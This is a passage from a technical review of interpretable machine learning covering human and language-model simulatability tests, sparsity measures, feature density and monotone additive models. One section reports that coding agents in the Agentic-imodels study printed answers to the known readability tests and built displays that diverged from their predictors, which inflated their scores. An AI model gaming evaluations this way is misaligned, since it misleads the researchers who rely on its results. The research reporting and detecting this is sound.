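| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

On the original case, Slack and colleagues found no evidence that logistic regression was easier to simulate than the neural network, probably because the worksheets reduced both models to the same multiplying and adding. On the changed case, people did better with logistic regression, and their answers for the neural network were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Completing a calculation evidently doesn't teach people much about how a change would affect the result. Even with the whole logistic regression formula laid out for them, more than half the participants got at least one of two yes-or-no questions wrong.

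Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs for each prediction. In their example tree, a case that stops at depth 5 takes 17 operations and one that reaches depth 10 takes 32. People took longer as the number of operations rose for all the models, and some spent over half an hour on a neural network. Trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose. The logistic regressions covered a narrow range of operation counts that did not overlap with the range for the neural networks, so the study cannot separate the effect of the number of operations from the effect of model type.

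Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the kind of complexity in hand-written sets of if-then rules. Participants used the rules to choose meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, to check a recommendation, or to judge whether a recommendation would still be right after one fact had changed. Of 900 recruits, 367 passed the practice questions and stayed in the analysis. Each extra line in the rules added about one second to the response time, and each extra intermediate concept added about six seconds. Repeating the same condition in several rules had no significant effect.

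None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think people took longer to avoid mistakes, as the instructions encouraged, and those who struggled most with the practice questions had already been excluded. The result is therefore weak evidence that complexity doesn't reduce accuracy. However, accuracy was significantly lower on questions about a changed fact than on plain simulation.

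They found that dividing a model into tidier parts can make it slower to use, which complicates the case for decomposability. Designers often name a recurring combination of conditions so that each rule becomes shorter. Participants took about 8 to 13 seconds longer with these named concepts than with longer rules that spelled out the conditions.

Asking people whether they understand a model may not show whether they can work out its output. In the first apartment experiment, people reported more confidence in the visible two-feature model but did not follow it more closely. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), which tested explanations of text and tabular models, found that users' ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it helped them simulate the model.

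People can sometimes predict a model's output correctly from knowledge of the subject, which weakens simulation tests. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) states the assumption behind such tests, that success shows some understanding of the model's rule only if domain knowledge and visual intuition cannot supply the answer. Slack and colleagues called their features a, b and c for this reason. Questions about what aliens eat also avoid the problem, because participants have no prior knowledge of the subject.

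### Agentic-imodels: a language model as the reader

Recruiting hundreds of people for every new model is slow, so some researchers now use a language model as the reader. Singh, Tan and colleagues (May 2026) based a score on such a reader in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*. They wanted regression models that AI agents can read when they analyse data.

Each test starts with artificial data from a known formula, such as y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus noise, and includes an irrelevant feature x₂. A program fits a model to the data and prints it as text. For a linear model, the text might be y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01. A language model, GPT-4o in most of the runs, receives this text and a question, such as what the fitted model predicts for x₀ = 2, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0. The correct answer is 2.98 × 2 + 0.01 = 5.97, and the program accepts any response within a tolerance of this value. The fitted model's score is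 the share of tests that the language model passes.

| Category | Tests | What the language model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 32 | Rank the features or find the irrelevant ones |
| Point simulation | 43 | Give the prediction for one case |
| Sensitivity analysis | 32 | Say how a change in an input alters the prediction |
| Counterfactual reasoning | 28 | Find the input that produces a given prediction |
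| Structural understanding | 28 | Find thresholds, or judge whether the model is compact |
| Complex function simulation | 37 | Predict when the data contain curves, steps or interactions |

Success in one category is weak evidence of success in another. Across all the models in the study, GPT-4o named the most important feature 97% of the time and got a simple point prediction right 90% of the time. When twelve features all contributed, it got the prediction right only 24% of the time. It solved a basic inverse problem 25% of the time, although for a linear model this takes one subtraction and one division.

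Singh and colleagues then had coding agents write new types of model, test them for accuracy and readability, and revise them repeatedly. The agents saw 43 of the 200 readability tests, and the other 157 were held out. On the held-out tests, ordinary linear regression scored 0.69 and TabPFN, an accurate pretrained neural network, scored 0.17. The agents' HingeEBM model scored 0.71 and predicted nearly as well as TabPFN. When four AI data-analysis agents were given a selection of the new models, their scores on real analysis problems rose by 8% to 73%.

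Explainable Boosting Machines, whose plots describe the model exactly, scored only 0.49. Their score fell to about zero when the newer GPT-5.4 was the reader. Singh and colleagues explain that GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the text lacked the necessary information, while GPT-4o guessed and was sometimes right. Neither language model received the plots, so the low score applies to the printed text.

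High scores also need careful interpretation. For eight of ten successful models that Singh and colleagues examined, the agents had designed the display separately from the predictor. HingeEBM, for example, predicts with bent lines but prints a single average slope for each feature. If a curve is flat up to 10 and then rises by 2 per unit, a printed slope of 1 is wrong on both sides of the bend. The printed equation is then a post-hoc explanation, even though the model's own code produces it. A reader can pass many of the tests by simulating this equation without being able to simulate the model.

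### How a simulator can bypass the explanation

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) examines tests in which a language model, the simulator, predicts the output of a text classifier. The simulator receives an explanation of the classifier and then predicts its answers for new texts. In one test, the classifier identifies a person's profession from a short biography. Simulators still scored above 0.7 on several datasets when they received no explanations and no examples of the classifier's behaviour.

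The researchers chose the test texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A simulator that always gave the true answer would therefore score 0.5. To reach 0.7, it must reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, which presumably happens when an ambiguous text misleads both. Adding explanations usually changed the scores only slightly. For the classifier that separated dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method explained "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", and another with "Scholarship" and "Professor". The average score was 0.712 with either method.

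Researchers often replace the class names with labels such as Class_0 so that a simulator can't guess the answer from what it already knows about, for example, dentists. Poché and colleagues got around this with an explanation that only associated Class_0 with the word "surgeon". It contained nothing about how the classifier works, yet it outperformed every genuine explanation method they tried. The models they used as simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did no step-by-step reasoning, so larger models may make better use of explanations.

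Prior knowledge is a smaller problem for Agentic-imodels, because knowing about the world doesn't reveal the coefficient of x₀. TabPFN's score of 0.17 roughly indicates how well guessing can score when the text is of little use. Leaked answers are a serious problem, though. Some of the coding agents' models printed the answers to the 43 known tests and scored much worse on the other 157. The held-out tests can detect memorised answers, but a simplified equation may still score well on them if it is close enough to the predictor on most questions.

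Some of these faults can be remedied. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) trains one simulator with explanations and another without them, and counts only the difference in accuracy, which subtracts whatever the simulator could have worked out alone. This method would not expose the surgeon trick. To catch that, Poché and colleagues recommend including a deliberately leaky explanation in every comparison.

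Even a score free of leakage would describe a reader whose limits differ from a person's. As language models get better at arithmetic, they will pass more tests on a model with 100 terms, but people will find that model as tedious as before. Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their score reflects human readability, and they leave the question to future user studies. Such a score could still help researchers decide which models are worth testing on people. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) uses an artificial reader for this purpose and deliberately limits its abilities. The reader can ignore all but a few features, and it learns only decision trees of depth two, because the researchers assume that people would struggle to grasp deeper logic in one session.

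## Sparsity: how much of the model there is to read

People simulated the two-feature apartment-price formula more accurately than the eight-feature one, and findings like this are a common reason for wanting sparse models. A program can measure sparsity just by counting, which makes it look like the easiest criterion to measure, but it is less obvious what to count.

### Features, interactions and steps

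The sleep apnea score that Rudin and colleagues reproduce is a very small GAM. It uses four features and no interactions, and it has five steps because the points for body mass index go up at 30 and again at 40. An EBM could use the same four features without interactions and have dozens of steps in its age curve alone. The two models would be equally sparse in features, but a doctor could memorise only the sleep apnea score.

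Some researchers therefore penalise steps. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, divide each feature into bins, give each bin a height, and minimise

classification loss + λ₂ × size of the contributions + λₛ × number of steps

A step is a place where two neighbouring bins have different heights, and the constants λ₂ and λₛ set the strength of the penalties. *Fast Sparse Classification for Generalized Linear and Additive Models* (2022) gets similar curves in a different way. It replaces a feature such as age with many yes-or-no features ("30 or over", "31 or over") and penalises the number that the model keeps. If the model keeps none of the age thresholds, the age curve is flat and the model does not use age. A penalty on steps can therefore remove whole features, but a penalty on features does not simplify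 the curves that remain.

### Searching for sparse models that still predict well

Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, define two measures of sparsity that apply to any model:

NF = features that can change the prediction ÷ all features

NI = pairs of features that interact ÷ all possible pairs

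Two features interact if the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. NI also includes implied pairs. If age interacts with working hours, and working hours with education, then age and education count as interacting even if the model has no term for them. With ten features there are 45 possible pairs, so NI is 3/45 instead of 2/45. Schneider and colleagues chose this rule to penalise models with many interactions or with terms that combine more than two features.

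Because both measures are proportions, a low value can still mean a lot of reading. The 77 interaction terms in Greenwell's insurance model are about 2% of the 3,570 possible pairs, but a reader still has 77 heat maps to inspect.

Schneider and colleagues then searched for models with low error, low NF, low NI and few non-monotone features. These aims conflict, so the search returns a set of compromises. A model belongs to this set if no other model found in the search beats it on all four measures. Their program, EAGGA, imitates evolution. Each candidate consists of settings for XGBoost (a popular program that adds up many decision trees) and a sorting of the features into groups. One group holds the features the model must ignore. Features in any other group may interact only with features in the same group. The program keeps a population of 100 candidates, makes new ones by copying groups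 from one candidate into another and moving features between groups at random, trains them, and keeps the best compromises.

In one example, the models had to predict high-ozone days from 72 features. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen high-ozone day a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary day, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Converted from proportions to counts, some of the results were:

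| Model | AUC | Features used | Interacting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAGGA, smallest | 0.802 | 1 | 0 |
| EAGGA | 0.878 | 5 | 0 |
| EAGGA | 0.895 | 32 | 0 |
| EAGGA, most accurate | 0.906 | 31 | 378 |
| EBM | 0.902 | 72 | 20 |
| XGBoost tuned for accuracy | 0.915 | 72 | 2,556 |

A sum of trees without interactions is a GAM, so the second model can be shown as five plots. Increasing the number of features from one to five raised the AUC by 0.076, while the next 27 features added only 0.017. The test set had about 845 days, so the smallest gaps in the table may be noise.

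Across twenty datasets, EAGGA found a model at least as good as the EBM on all four measures, and better on at least one, in 46% of runs on average. EAGGA only had to match the EBM's accuracy and number of interactions to do this, which makes the result less impressive. Schneider and colleagues always give the EBM the worst possible NF of 1, because its training cycles through every feature, and they also assume the worst value for monotonicity. They add that a model with low values on all their measures can still be complex, and that experts have to check whether its groups of features make sense.

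### Feature density

NF treats a nearly flat curve and a steep one alike. An EBM with 72 curves might get almost all its accuracy from five of them, and NF would still be 1. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, proposed a measure that takes account of how much each curve contributes to accuracy. They calculate it from a finished model:

1. Remove all the curves, leaving only the intercept, and record the error on the test data.
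2. Try adding back each curve in turn, and keep the one that most reduces the error on a separate validation set. Record the new test error.
3. Repeat until all the curves are back.
4. Rescale the recorded errors so that the first is 100 and the last is 0, plot them against the number of curves, and take the area under the line, divided by the number of features.

Suppose that two models with four features each produce these errors (the numbers are invented):

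| Curves restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Model B | 100 | 70 | 45 | 20 | 0 |

The trapezoid rule joins the points with straight lines, so the first and last errors count at half their value. Model A's feature density is (50 + 10 + 4 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 16.25, and model B's is (50 + 70 + 45 + 20 + 0) / 4 = 46.25. A higher value means a denser model. If every curve were equally useful, the error would fall in a straight line and the density would be 50.

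The lowest possible density, reached when a single curve accounts for the whole reduction in error, is 50 divided by the number of features. That is 12.5 for four features and 0.9 for 57, so densities can be compared only between models trained on the same dataset. Density also doesn't reflect a model's accuracy, because the rescaling sets every model's final error to 0.

Chang and colleagues compared the ordinary EBM with a greedy version, EBM-BF, which adds each new tree to whichever feature reduces the error most instead of taking the features in turn. A feature that adds little beyond a stronger one therefore gets few trees or none. Over ten datasets, the average density was 20.4 for the EBM and 16.2 for the greedy version, and the EBM was denser on all ten. Even the densest method they tried averaged only 21.7. Most of these models evidently get most of their accuracy from a minority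 of their curves, so a reader with limited time could learn a lot from a few plots. The remaining plots may still matter greatly for unusual cases.

### What a short model can hide

The case for sparsity is mostly practical. Rudin and colleagues point out that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once, and that a short model is easier to troubleshoot. A clerk can check five inputs properly, but COMPAS could require over 130, and typing errors in them have affected its results. A short model also makes it easier to see what changing an input would do. For example, a patient who develops hypertension gains 4 points on the apnea score, and no other row changes.

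The limit of seven matters most for models that people have to memorise, because someone with printed plots can study them one at a time. Rudin and colleagues don't equate sparsity with interpretability, and they accept that extremely small models almost always lose some accuracy.

Chang and colleagues object that a sparse model can hide bias in correlated features. Suppose that most members of group A live in district 1 and most other people live in district 2. A dense model adds 0.4 to the score for group A and another 0.4 for district 1, and subtracts the same amounts for everyone else and for district 2. A sparse model leaves out the group and adds 0.8 for district 1 or subtracts 0.8 for district 2. A member of group A in district 1 gets +0.8 from both models, but the sparse model has no curve for the group, so a reader may conclude that it treats the groups alike. The scores differ for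 people who don't fit the pattern, such as a member of group A in district 2, who gets 0 from the dense model and −0.8 from the sparse one.

Something similar happened with the COMPAS dataset, which covers 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The EBM's plots showed clear effects of race and sex, while those of the greedy version showed little or none. Their AUCs were almost equal, at 0.743 and 0.745. Chang and colleagues say there is no easy way to judge which model is closer to the real causes. They prefer the dense EBM here because its plots at least alert people to a possible bias to investigate. This is a problem for the argument that readable plots make a model transparent, because the sparse model's plots are exact and easy to read, and readers can still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

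### Losses for small groups

Chang and colleagues also suspected that sparse models predict less well for minorities, since a feature that matters only to a few people adds little to overall accuracy. They compared the two EBMs on the COMPAS data and the Adult census income data. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to what happened.

| Dataset and group | People | EBM | Greedy EBM | Change in loss |
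|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, all | 6,172 | 0.586 | 0.589 | +0.49% |
| COMPAS, White | 2,103 | 0.590 | 0.590 | −0.02% |
| COMPAS, Asian | 31 | 0.470 | 0.500 | +6.48% |
| COMPAS, Native American | 11 | 0.571 | 0.558 | −2.26% |
| Adult, all | 32,561 | 0.265 | 0.279 | +5.27% |
| Adult, White | 27,816 | 0.277 | 0.291 | +5.17% |
| Adult, "Other" | 271 | 0.137 | 0.164 | +19.05% |

The figure for Asian defendants comes from too few people to support a conclusion. Their loss rose by an average of 0.030 across 31 people, or 0.93 in total. If the greedy model gave one defendant's actual outcome a probability of 0.2 where the EBM gave it 0.5, that person's loss alone would rise by 0.92. A single defendant could therefore account for nearly the whole difference, and the paper gives no margins of error for these groups. The loss for the 11 Native American defendants fell, which is equally weak evidence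 in the other direction.

The result for the 271 people classed as "Other" is more robust, since it would take about eight changes of that size to produce it. But the percentage exaggerates the harm, because the group's loss was low to begin with. Its percentage rise was nearly four times that of White people, while its absolute rise, 0.027, was about twice theirs. The choice of scale can also reverse a comparison. In the Adult data, the greedy version raised the loss by a larger percentage for women (7.39%) than for men (4.78%), but by a smaller absolute amount (0.011 against 0.015).

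When Chang and colleagues removed race from the ordinary EBM and retrained it, the loss for "Other" rose by only 1.04%, which suggests that neglect of race is not the main reason for the 19.05%. Removing sex gave a clearer result. The loss rose by 5.78% for the 10,771 women and 1.54% for the 21,790 men, and the absolute increase was also larger for women. This is fairly good evidence that leaving out a feature can increase the loss more for one group than for another. There is weaker evidence that sparse training has this effect in general, because the comparison covers two datasets and one pair of algorithms. Chang and colleagues' broader preference for dense, tree-based GAMs also rests on separate tests of data fidelity.

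### How advocates of sparse models can reply

One reply is that the greedy EBM is a poor example of a sparse model, because it picks the most useful feature at each step and does not search for the best small model overall. Many other methods shrink all the coefficients until some reach zero. Rudin and colleagues object that a penalty strong enough to remove most terms also distorts those that remain, so *Fast Sparse Classification for Generalized Linear and Additive Models* penalises the number of terms directly. Better optimisation may well recover some of the lost accuracy, but it does not stop bias from being hidden, because a model can still use fewer terms by keeping only one of two features that carry the same information.

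Zhong and colleagues propose a more useful remedy, examining many good models instead of one. Their method approximates the set of sparse GAMs whose total loss, including the penalties, stays below a chosen limit. It then finds each feature's lowest and highest importance in the set, where importance is the average distance of the feature's curve from zero. In the example of the two districts, the group has an importance of 0.4 in the dense model and 0 in the sparse one. If both models are in the set, the group's importance ranges from 0 to at least 0.4, so an analyst can see that the missing curve doesn't show that the group is irrelevant.

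This works only if the feature is in the set to begin with. To cover many models quickly, Zhong and colleagues start from one moderately large model and consider the smaller ones they can make by merging its steps. If the starting model has no steps for race, neither will any of the smaller ones. Analysts worried about race therefore have to make sure that the starting model includes it. They can also compare the average predictions for each group, which would reveal the difference between the districts' residents whatever the curves look like, if the data include each person's group.

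### Feature selection in neural additive models

Neural additive models also need sparsity because they have a separate network for every term. A model with 500 features and all their pairs would have 125,250 networks. *Sparse Neural Additive Model*, by Xu, Bu and colleagues, penalizes each feature's network as a unit, so that training can remove the whole network.

Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, instead fix the number of curves in advance and let training choose the features. Each network first receives a weighted mixture of all the features. Over the first 4,000 training steps, the weights concentrate until each network receives a single feature, and training then continues with that choice fixed. Shirakawa Lab had already announced the method in *Accepted to PAKDD 2024* (2024), for a conference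 in May of that year.

On a dataset with 2,000 features, the full neural additive model classified 89.5% of the test cases correctly. With 500 curves it classified 89.3% correctly, and with 50 it classified 84.4%. Removing three quarters of the curves barely reduced accuracy, but few people would read the 500 that remained. Kishimoto and colleagues suggest using as many curves as the hardware allows when accuracy is the priority, and they say the method's advantages fade below 100 features. The method's main benefit is that it reduces computation. One of their other datasets consists of pictures of clothes, in which each feature is a single pixel, so a reader would learn little about the model from even a handful of curves.

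Selecting features by their individual curves can also discard important ones. *SelectPFN* (2026) points out that sparse additive models cannot detect a variable that matters only through an interaction. Such a variable has a flat curve, so a penalty on curves will remove it.

*SCAN* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) avoids this by learning which features to combine, and how many, during training. Each building block of the model gives every feature a share, and the shares add up to 1. Training concentrates the shares on a few features, and the program then deletes any feature with a share of 0.01 or less. Another set of weights, shared by all the blocks, guides them towards the same relevant features. On Madelon, an artificial dataset in which only a few of the 500 features matter and many of their effects are joint, SCAN reached an AUC of 0.895, against 0.818 for an EBM and 0.894 for XGBoost. Without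 the shared weights it reached 0.785. But SCAN can put three or more features into one term, and neither a curve nor a single heat map can show such a term in full, so people may have fewer features to consider but harder terms to read.

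## Monotonicity and smoothness: the shape of each curve

Sparsity limits how many curves people have to read, but a single curve can still be hard to describe. Two of the proposed criteria, monotonicity and smoothness, restrict its shape. Monotonicity rules out changes of direction, and smoothness rules out sudden changes in height. Neither implies the other, because a curve that only rises can do so in abrupt steps, and a smooth curve can go up and down.

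### Reading the direction from one curve

A prediction is monotone increasing in a feature if raising that feature, with all the others held fixed, never lowers the prediction. It is monotone decreasing if raising the feature never raises the prediction. Flat stretches are allowed in both cases. A lender might require, for example, that the predicted risk of default never falls as the number of missed payments goes up. (Schneider and colleagues' search for simple models counted the features without this property.)

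For a black box, checking this means trying every combination of the other features. In a GAM without interactions, one curve is enough. As in the census example, changing a person's age changes only the age curve's contribution to the score. The logistic function rises with the score, so the probability moves in the same direction as the curve, whatever the other features are. The prediction is therefore monotone in age exactly when the age curve is. (A few links, such as the reciprocal, reverse the direction, and a rising curve then means a falling prediction.)

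A program can check exactly whether a step curve is monotonic by comparing each bin with its neighbour. In the toy model with Fiji and Peru, the heights for the number were +42.28, +15.45 and −57.72, so two comparisons prove that the prediction never rises as the number increases.

Splines and neural curves also change between the points where a program evaluates them. For example, f(x) = x + 0.3·sin(2πx) equals x at 0, 1, 2 and 3, so those points lie on a straight line. But between about 0.34 and 0.66 the curve falls from 0.59 to 0.41, and it drops by the same amount in every later interval. Checking the slope at the whole numbers doesn't reveal these drops, because the slope is positive at all of them.

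A finer grid would catch this dip, but ruling out all dips requires information about the curve between grid points. For a cubic spline, the slope on each piece is a quadratic, so a program can calculate its minimum. For a ReLU network, a program can check the slope of every straight segment. For other smooth curves, it can use a limit on how fast the slope changes. If grid points are h apart, every point on the curve is within h/2 of one. If the slope also changes by at most M per unit, the curve never falls as long as the slope is at least M·h/2 at every grid point.

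### Editing a curve or constraining its training

An analyst who finds an unwanted dip can edit the fitted curve or retrain the model with a monotonicity constraint. InterpretML's developers and users discuss the choice in *Monotone models*, a public thread started by the user Garve. The developers' editing tool is isotonic regression, which finds the monotone curve closest to the fitted one, giving more weight to bins with more training cases. Suppose four bins have heights of 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, with 300 cases in the second bin and 100 in the third. The method replaces the two out-of-order heights, 0.5 and 0.3, with their weighted average, 0.45, and leaves the other two unchanged.

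Garve objected that this alters the output without changing what the model learned, and several users also wanted the constraint in training. The developers replied that training tends to compensate for constraints through correlated features. In their example, a dataset contains two copies of the same feature and the analyst constrains only one. Suppose the best fit is a contribution of −x, but the analyst requires a rising curve for the first copy. Training can give the first copy +x and the second −2x. The constrained plot then rises as required, but the prediction falls as the feature increases, because the two copies change together in every real case. The model still satisfies the definition of monotonicity, which holds the second copy fixed. Editing the curve after training prevents this compensation, although the second copy keeps the slope it already had.

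EBMs now support both approaches. The developers almost always recommend editing, except for investigation or when the analyst is certain that the process behind the data is monotone, as in some physical systems. One developer agreed that constraints in training are best when every feature needs a fixed direction.

Hu, Aramideh and colleagues (2023) explain in *Monotone Tree-Based GAMI Models by Adapting XGBoost* that a soft constraint in training penalizes violations but doesn't guarantee that none remain, while a hard constraint makes them impossible. In boosted trees, for instance, the algorithm can reject any split that goes in the wrong direction. A monotone constraint can also replace some of the tuning. According to *Statistical Inference for Additive Monotone Models under the Fixed Lattice Design* (2026), least-squares fits under such constraints need no tuning parameter, whereas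 spline fits typically do.

### Monotone neural additive models for credit scoring

Chen and Ye (2022), in *Monotonic Neural Additive Models*, start with a penalty and raise it until the violations they measure have gone. For each feature that should raise the risk of default, they compute the slope of its curve at evenly spaced points and penalise

λ × sum of max(0, −slope)²

The penalty is zero for a rising curve. If the penalty is above zero after training, the researchers increase λ and train again. They note that the grid is sufficient only if the curves are smooth enough. Each of their networks has two hidden units, so a curve can't have many dips, though large weights could still produce a narrow one.

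They tested the method on 30,000 credit card holders in Taiwan and on about 121,000 borrowers from a public competition on the website Kaggle. These are the AUCs on the test data:

| Model | Taiwan | Kaggle |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.736 | 0.779 |
| Fully connected neural network | 0.789 | 0.800 |
| Neural additive model | 0.789 | 0.800 |
| Monotone neural additive model | 0.792 | 0.800 |

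The constraint did not reduce accuracy on either dataset. Other recent work mostly agrees. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025), a benchmark of boosted trees for credit default, found that monotonicity worsened predictions only modestly, and often negligibly, especially on large datasets. *ParamBoost* (2026), which fits curves made of cubic pieces, found a larger effect in a model of how people choose to travel, where monotonicity worsened the predictions more than any other constraint unless the curvature was constrained as well.

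Chen and Ye also wanted pairwise monotonicity, a property that no single curve can show. The Kaggle data count how often each borrower paid 30–59, 60–89, and 90 or more days late. All three curves of the unconstrained model rose, as they should. But the curve for 30–59 days rose faster than the one for 60–89 days, so a borrower who was already a month late could get a better credit score by waiting another month. In an additive model, pairwise monotonicity holds if, at every count, the curve for the longer delay is at least as steep as the curve for the shorter one. A reader can spot a violation only by comparing the two plots on the same vertical scale.

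### A rising curve with a falling prediction

One curve settles the direction only if the other terms stay the same. A term that depends on two features can change when either of them does. Suppose that a model has an intercept of 0, a rising curve f₁ = x₁ and the interaction

f₁₂ = −4·x₁·(x₂ − 0.5)

where x₁ has an average of zero and x₂ is 0 or 1 with equal chance, independently of x₁.

| x₂ | Interaction | Curve plus interaction | Score as x₁ goes from −1 to 1 | Probability |
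|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2x₁ | 3x₁ | −3 to 3 | 0.05 to 0.95 |
| 1 | −2x₁ | −x₁ | 1 to −1 | 0.73 to 0.27 |

The plot of f₁ rises, but raising x₁ lowers the prediction for half the population. The plot is correct because it shows x₁, which is the average of 3x₁ in one half and −x₁ in the other. The heat map for the pair contains the missing information, but the reader has to add it to the curve. Isotonic regression would leave this model unchanged because f₁ is already monotone.

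A monotone model can also have components that are not monotone. In one of Hu and colleagues' simulations, part of the score is x₃ + x₄ + x₃x₄, with both features between −1 and 1. Raising x₃ by one unit adds 1 + x₄, which is never negative, so the score is monotone. But the interaction x₃x₄ on its own falls as x₃ rises whenever x₄ is negative. Hu and colleagues add that even the single-feature curves of a monotone model may dip, particularly when the features are correlated. Flattening those dips could therefore make the model non-monotone.

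For this reason they constrain the whole model instead of its parts. They choose the interactions, train a monotone XGBoost model restricted to those interactions, and then split that model into curves and heat maps. They leave open whether the curve of a monotone feature should also be monotone.

A program can still check the fitted model. For each step along x₁, it adds the change in the curve to the most negative change each interaction could contribute at any value of the other feature. If no total is below zero, the prediction is monotone in x₁. The check is again exact for step curves, although it may report violations for combinations of feature values that no real person has.

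### Three or more classes

Models with more than two classes have a separate curve for each class, for each feature. For example, one feature x could give three classes the scores x, 2x and 0. The software converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax, which raises e to the power of each class's score and divides each result by the sum of the results.

| x | Scores | Probability of class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
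|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 0 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.02 |

Class 1's curve rises throughout, but the probability of class 1 falls from 0.33 to 0.12 because class 2's score rises faster. This example has no interaction, and the plots show the scores exactly.

*Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2019) deals with this problem by using the fact that adding the same function of x to every class's score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. One model therefore has infinitely many sets of exact plots. The paper shows six sets for a toy model with three classes. All the curves rise in one set and fall in another, yet the predictions are the same. Two-class models avoid this ambiguity because the usual form fixes one class's score at zero, leaving only the other to plot.

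They propose two axioms for choosing among these sets:

- **Monotonicity.** At each value of a feature, a class's curve must not move in the opposite direction to the average change in the logarithm of that class's probability. The average covers the cases with that value.
- **Smoothness.** Among the sets of curves that give the same predictions, the chosen one must have the smallest total quadratic variation.

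For a step curve, quadratic variation is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring heights. For a continuous curve, it is the integral of the squared slope, plus the squared size of any jumps.

The method takes a trained model and, at each value of the feature, chooses one slope to add to all the classes' curves. Adding minus the average of the classes' slopes minimises the squared slopes. If that would make a curve move against its class's probability, the method adjusts the added slope just enough to prevent it. Zhang and colleagues prove that a suitable slope always exists. Summing the added slopes along the axis gives the common function, and the predictions stay unchanged.

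In the example above, the slopes are 1, 2 and 0, with an average of 1. Subtracting x from every score gives the curves 0, x and −x. Class 2's curve now rises and class 3's falls, as their probabilities do. Class 1's curve becomes flat, so a reader would not expect its probability to fall from 0.33 to 0.12. The axiom allows this because it only forbids a curve from moving in the opposite direction to its probability. And since the axiom concerns an average over cases, a probability in a model with several features can move against its curve for some people.

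The corrected plots were even more informative on real data. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on nearly four million American births in 2011, with one class for survival and eleven for causes of death. The usual plots show each cause relative to survival, and all eleven curves fell as birthweight rose to 3 kg. A medical expert who saw them asked why the risk didn't differ more by cause. The corrected plots showed that the smallest babies were less likely than others to die in accidents, and that deaths from congenital malformations peaked at a birthweight of about 1.5 kg.

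### What smoothing does to a real jump

"Smooth" can mean that a curve has no jumps, that it has no corners, or that it doesn't change much over a short distance. Quadratic variation measures the last of these, so a flat line is the smoothest curve by that measure. Spline software usually penalises curvature instead, so any straight line counts as perfectly smooth, however steep it is.

Because quadratic variation squares each step, one large jump adds more to it than several small steps with the same total rise. A curve that rises by 1 in a single step has a quadratic variation of 1. If it rises by the same amount in ten steps of 0.1, the total is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. A training method that penalises quadratic variation will therefore spread a rise over many small steps unless a jump fits the data much better.

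Smoothing a real jump produces errors on both sides of it. Suppose a benefit that starts at 65 adds 1 to the score from that birthday. A smoother that averages over five years in each direction gives 0.4 at age 64 instead of 0, and 0.6 at age 66 instead of 1. It also hides the fact that something changes at 65. Without smoothing, however, a flexible curve will show jumps that come only from noise, and a reader can't tell from the plot which ones are real. A later section considers whether the jumps that spline models miss in hospital data are genuine.

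Zhang and colleagues argue for smoothness on the grounds that people's eyes go to the breaks in an otherwise smooth curve, so removing unnecessary breaks makes the real ones stand out. Their method can do this without losing accuracy, because it only chooses between sets of curves that give the same predictions. It removes jumps that all the classes share, which have no effect on the probabilities, and leaves visible any jump in one class relative to the others. Smoothing during training changes the predictions, so it could reduce accuracy.

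### Easier to understand, or easier to accept

Monotone curves are arguably easier to understand. Someone who knows that a curve never falls can tell which way any increase will move the prediction without reading any heights. The highest and lowest contributions are always at the two ends. Reasons for decisions also stay consistent. A participant in Garve's thread who works under regulation pointed out that "your total debt is too high" makes sense as a reason for refusing a loan. With a U-shaped debt curve, the lender would have to tell some applicants that their debt was too high and others that it was too low.

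But a U-shaped curve isn't hard to read, and Räz's small decision trees were readable without being monotone. In the template they use for their star ratings, Sudjianto and Zhang describe smooth effects as relatively easy to interpret, but they ask for monotone effects when expert knowledge calls for them. Experts would reject a curve that rises where they expect it to fall, even though it is monotone and readable.

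Experiments with experts mostly measure whether they accept a model. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, trained short lists of if-then rules to screen patients for early dementia. Without monotonicity constraints, the lists sometimes used a wrong answer on a memory test as evidence that a patient was healthy. Two neurologists rated 16 constrained and 16 unconstrained lists from 0 to 10 on how willing they would be to follow them. One gave average ratings of 5.56 with the constraints and 3.25 without, and the other gave 2.38 and 0.25. The ratings were more closely related to violations of the expected direction than to the length of the list. The neurologist who gave higher ratings had worked on the project for about a year and knew its aim, but the other, who was unaffiliated, also rated the constrained lists about two points higher. A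 later study by the same team, *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), also found experts more willing on average to use constrained rules. Neither study shows that the experts could work out a constrained model's predictions more accurately.

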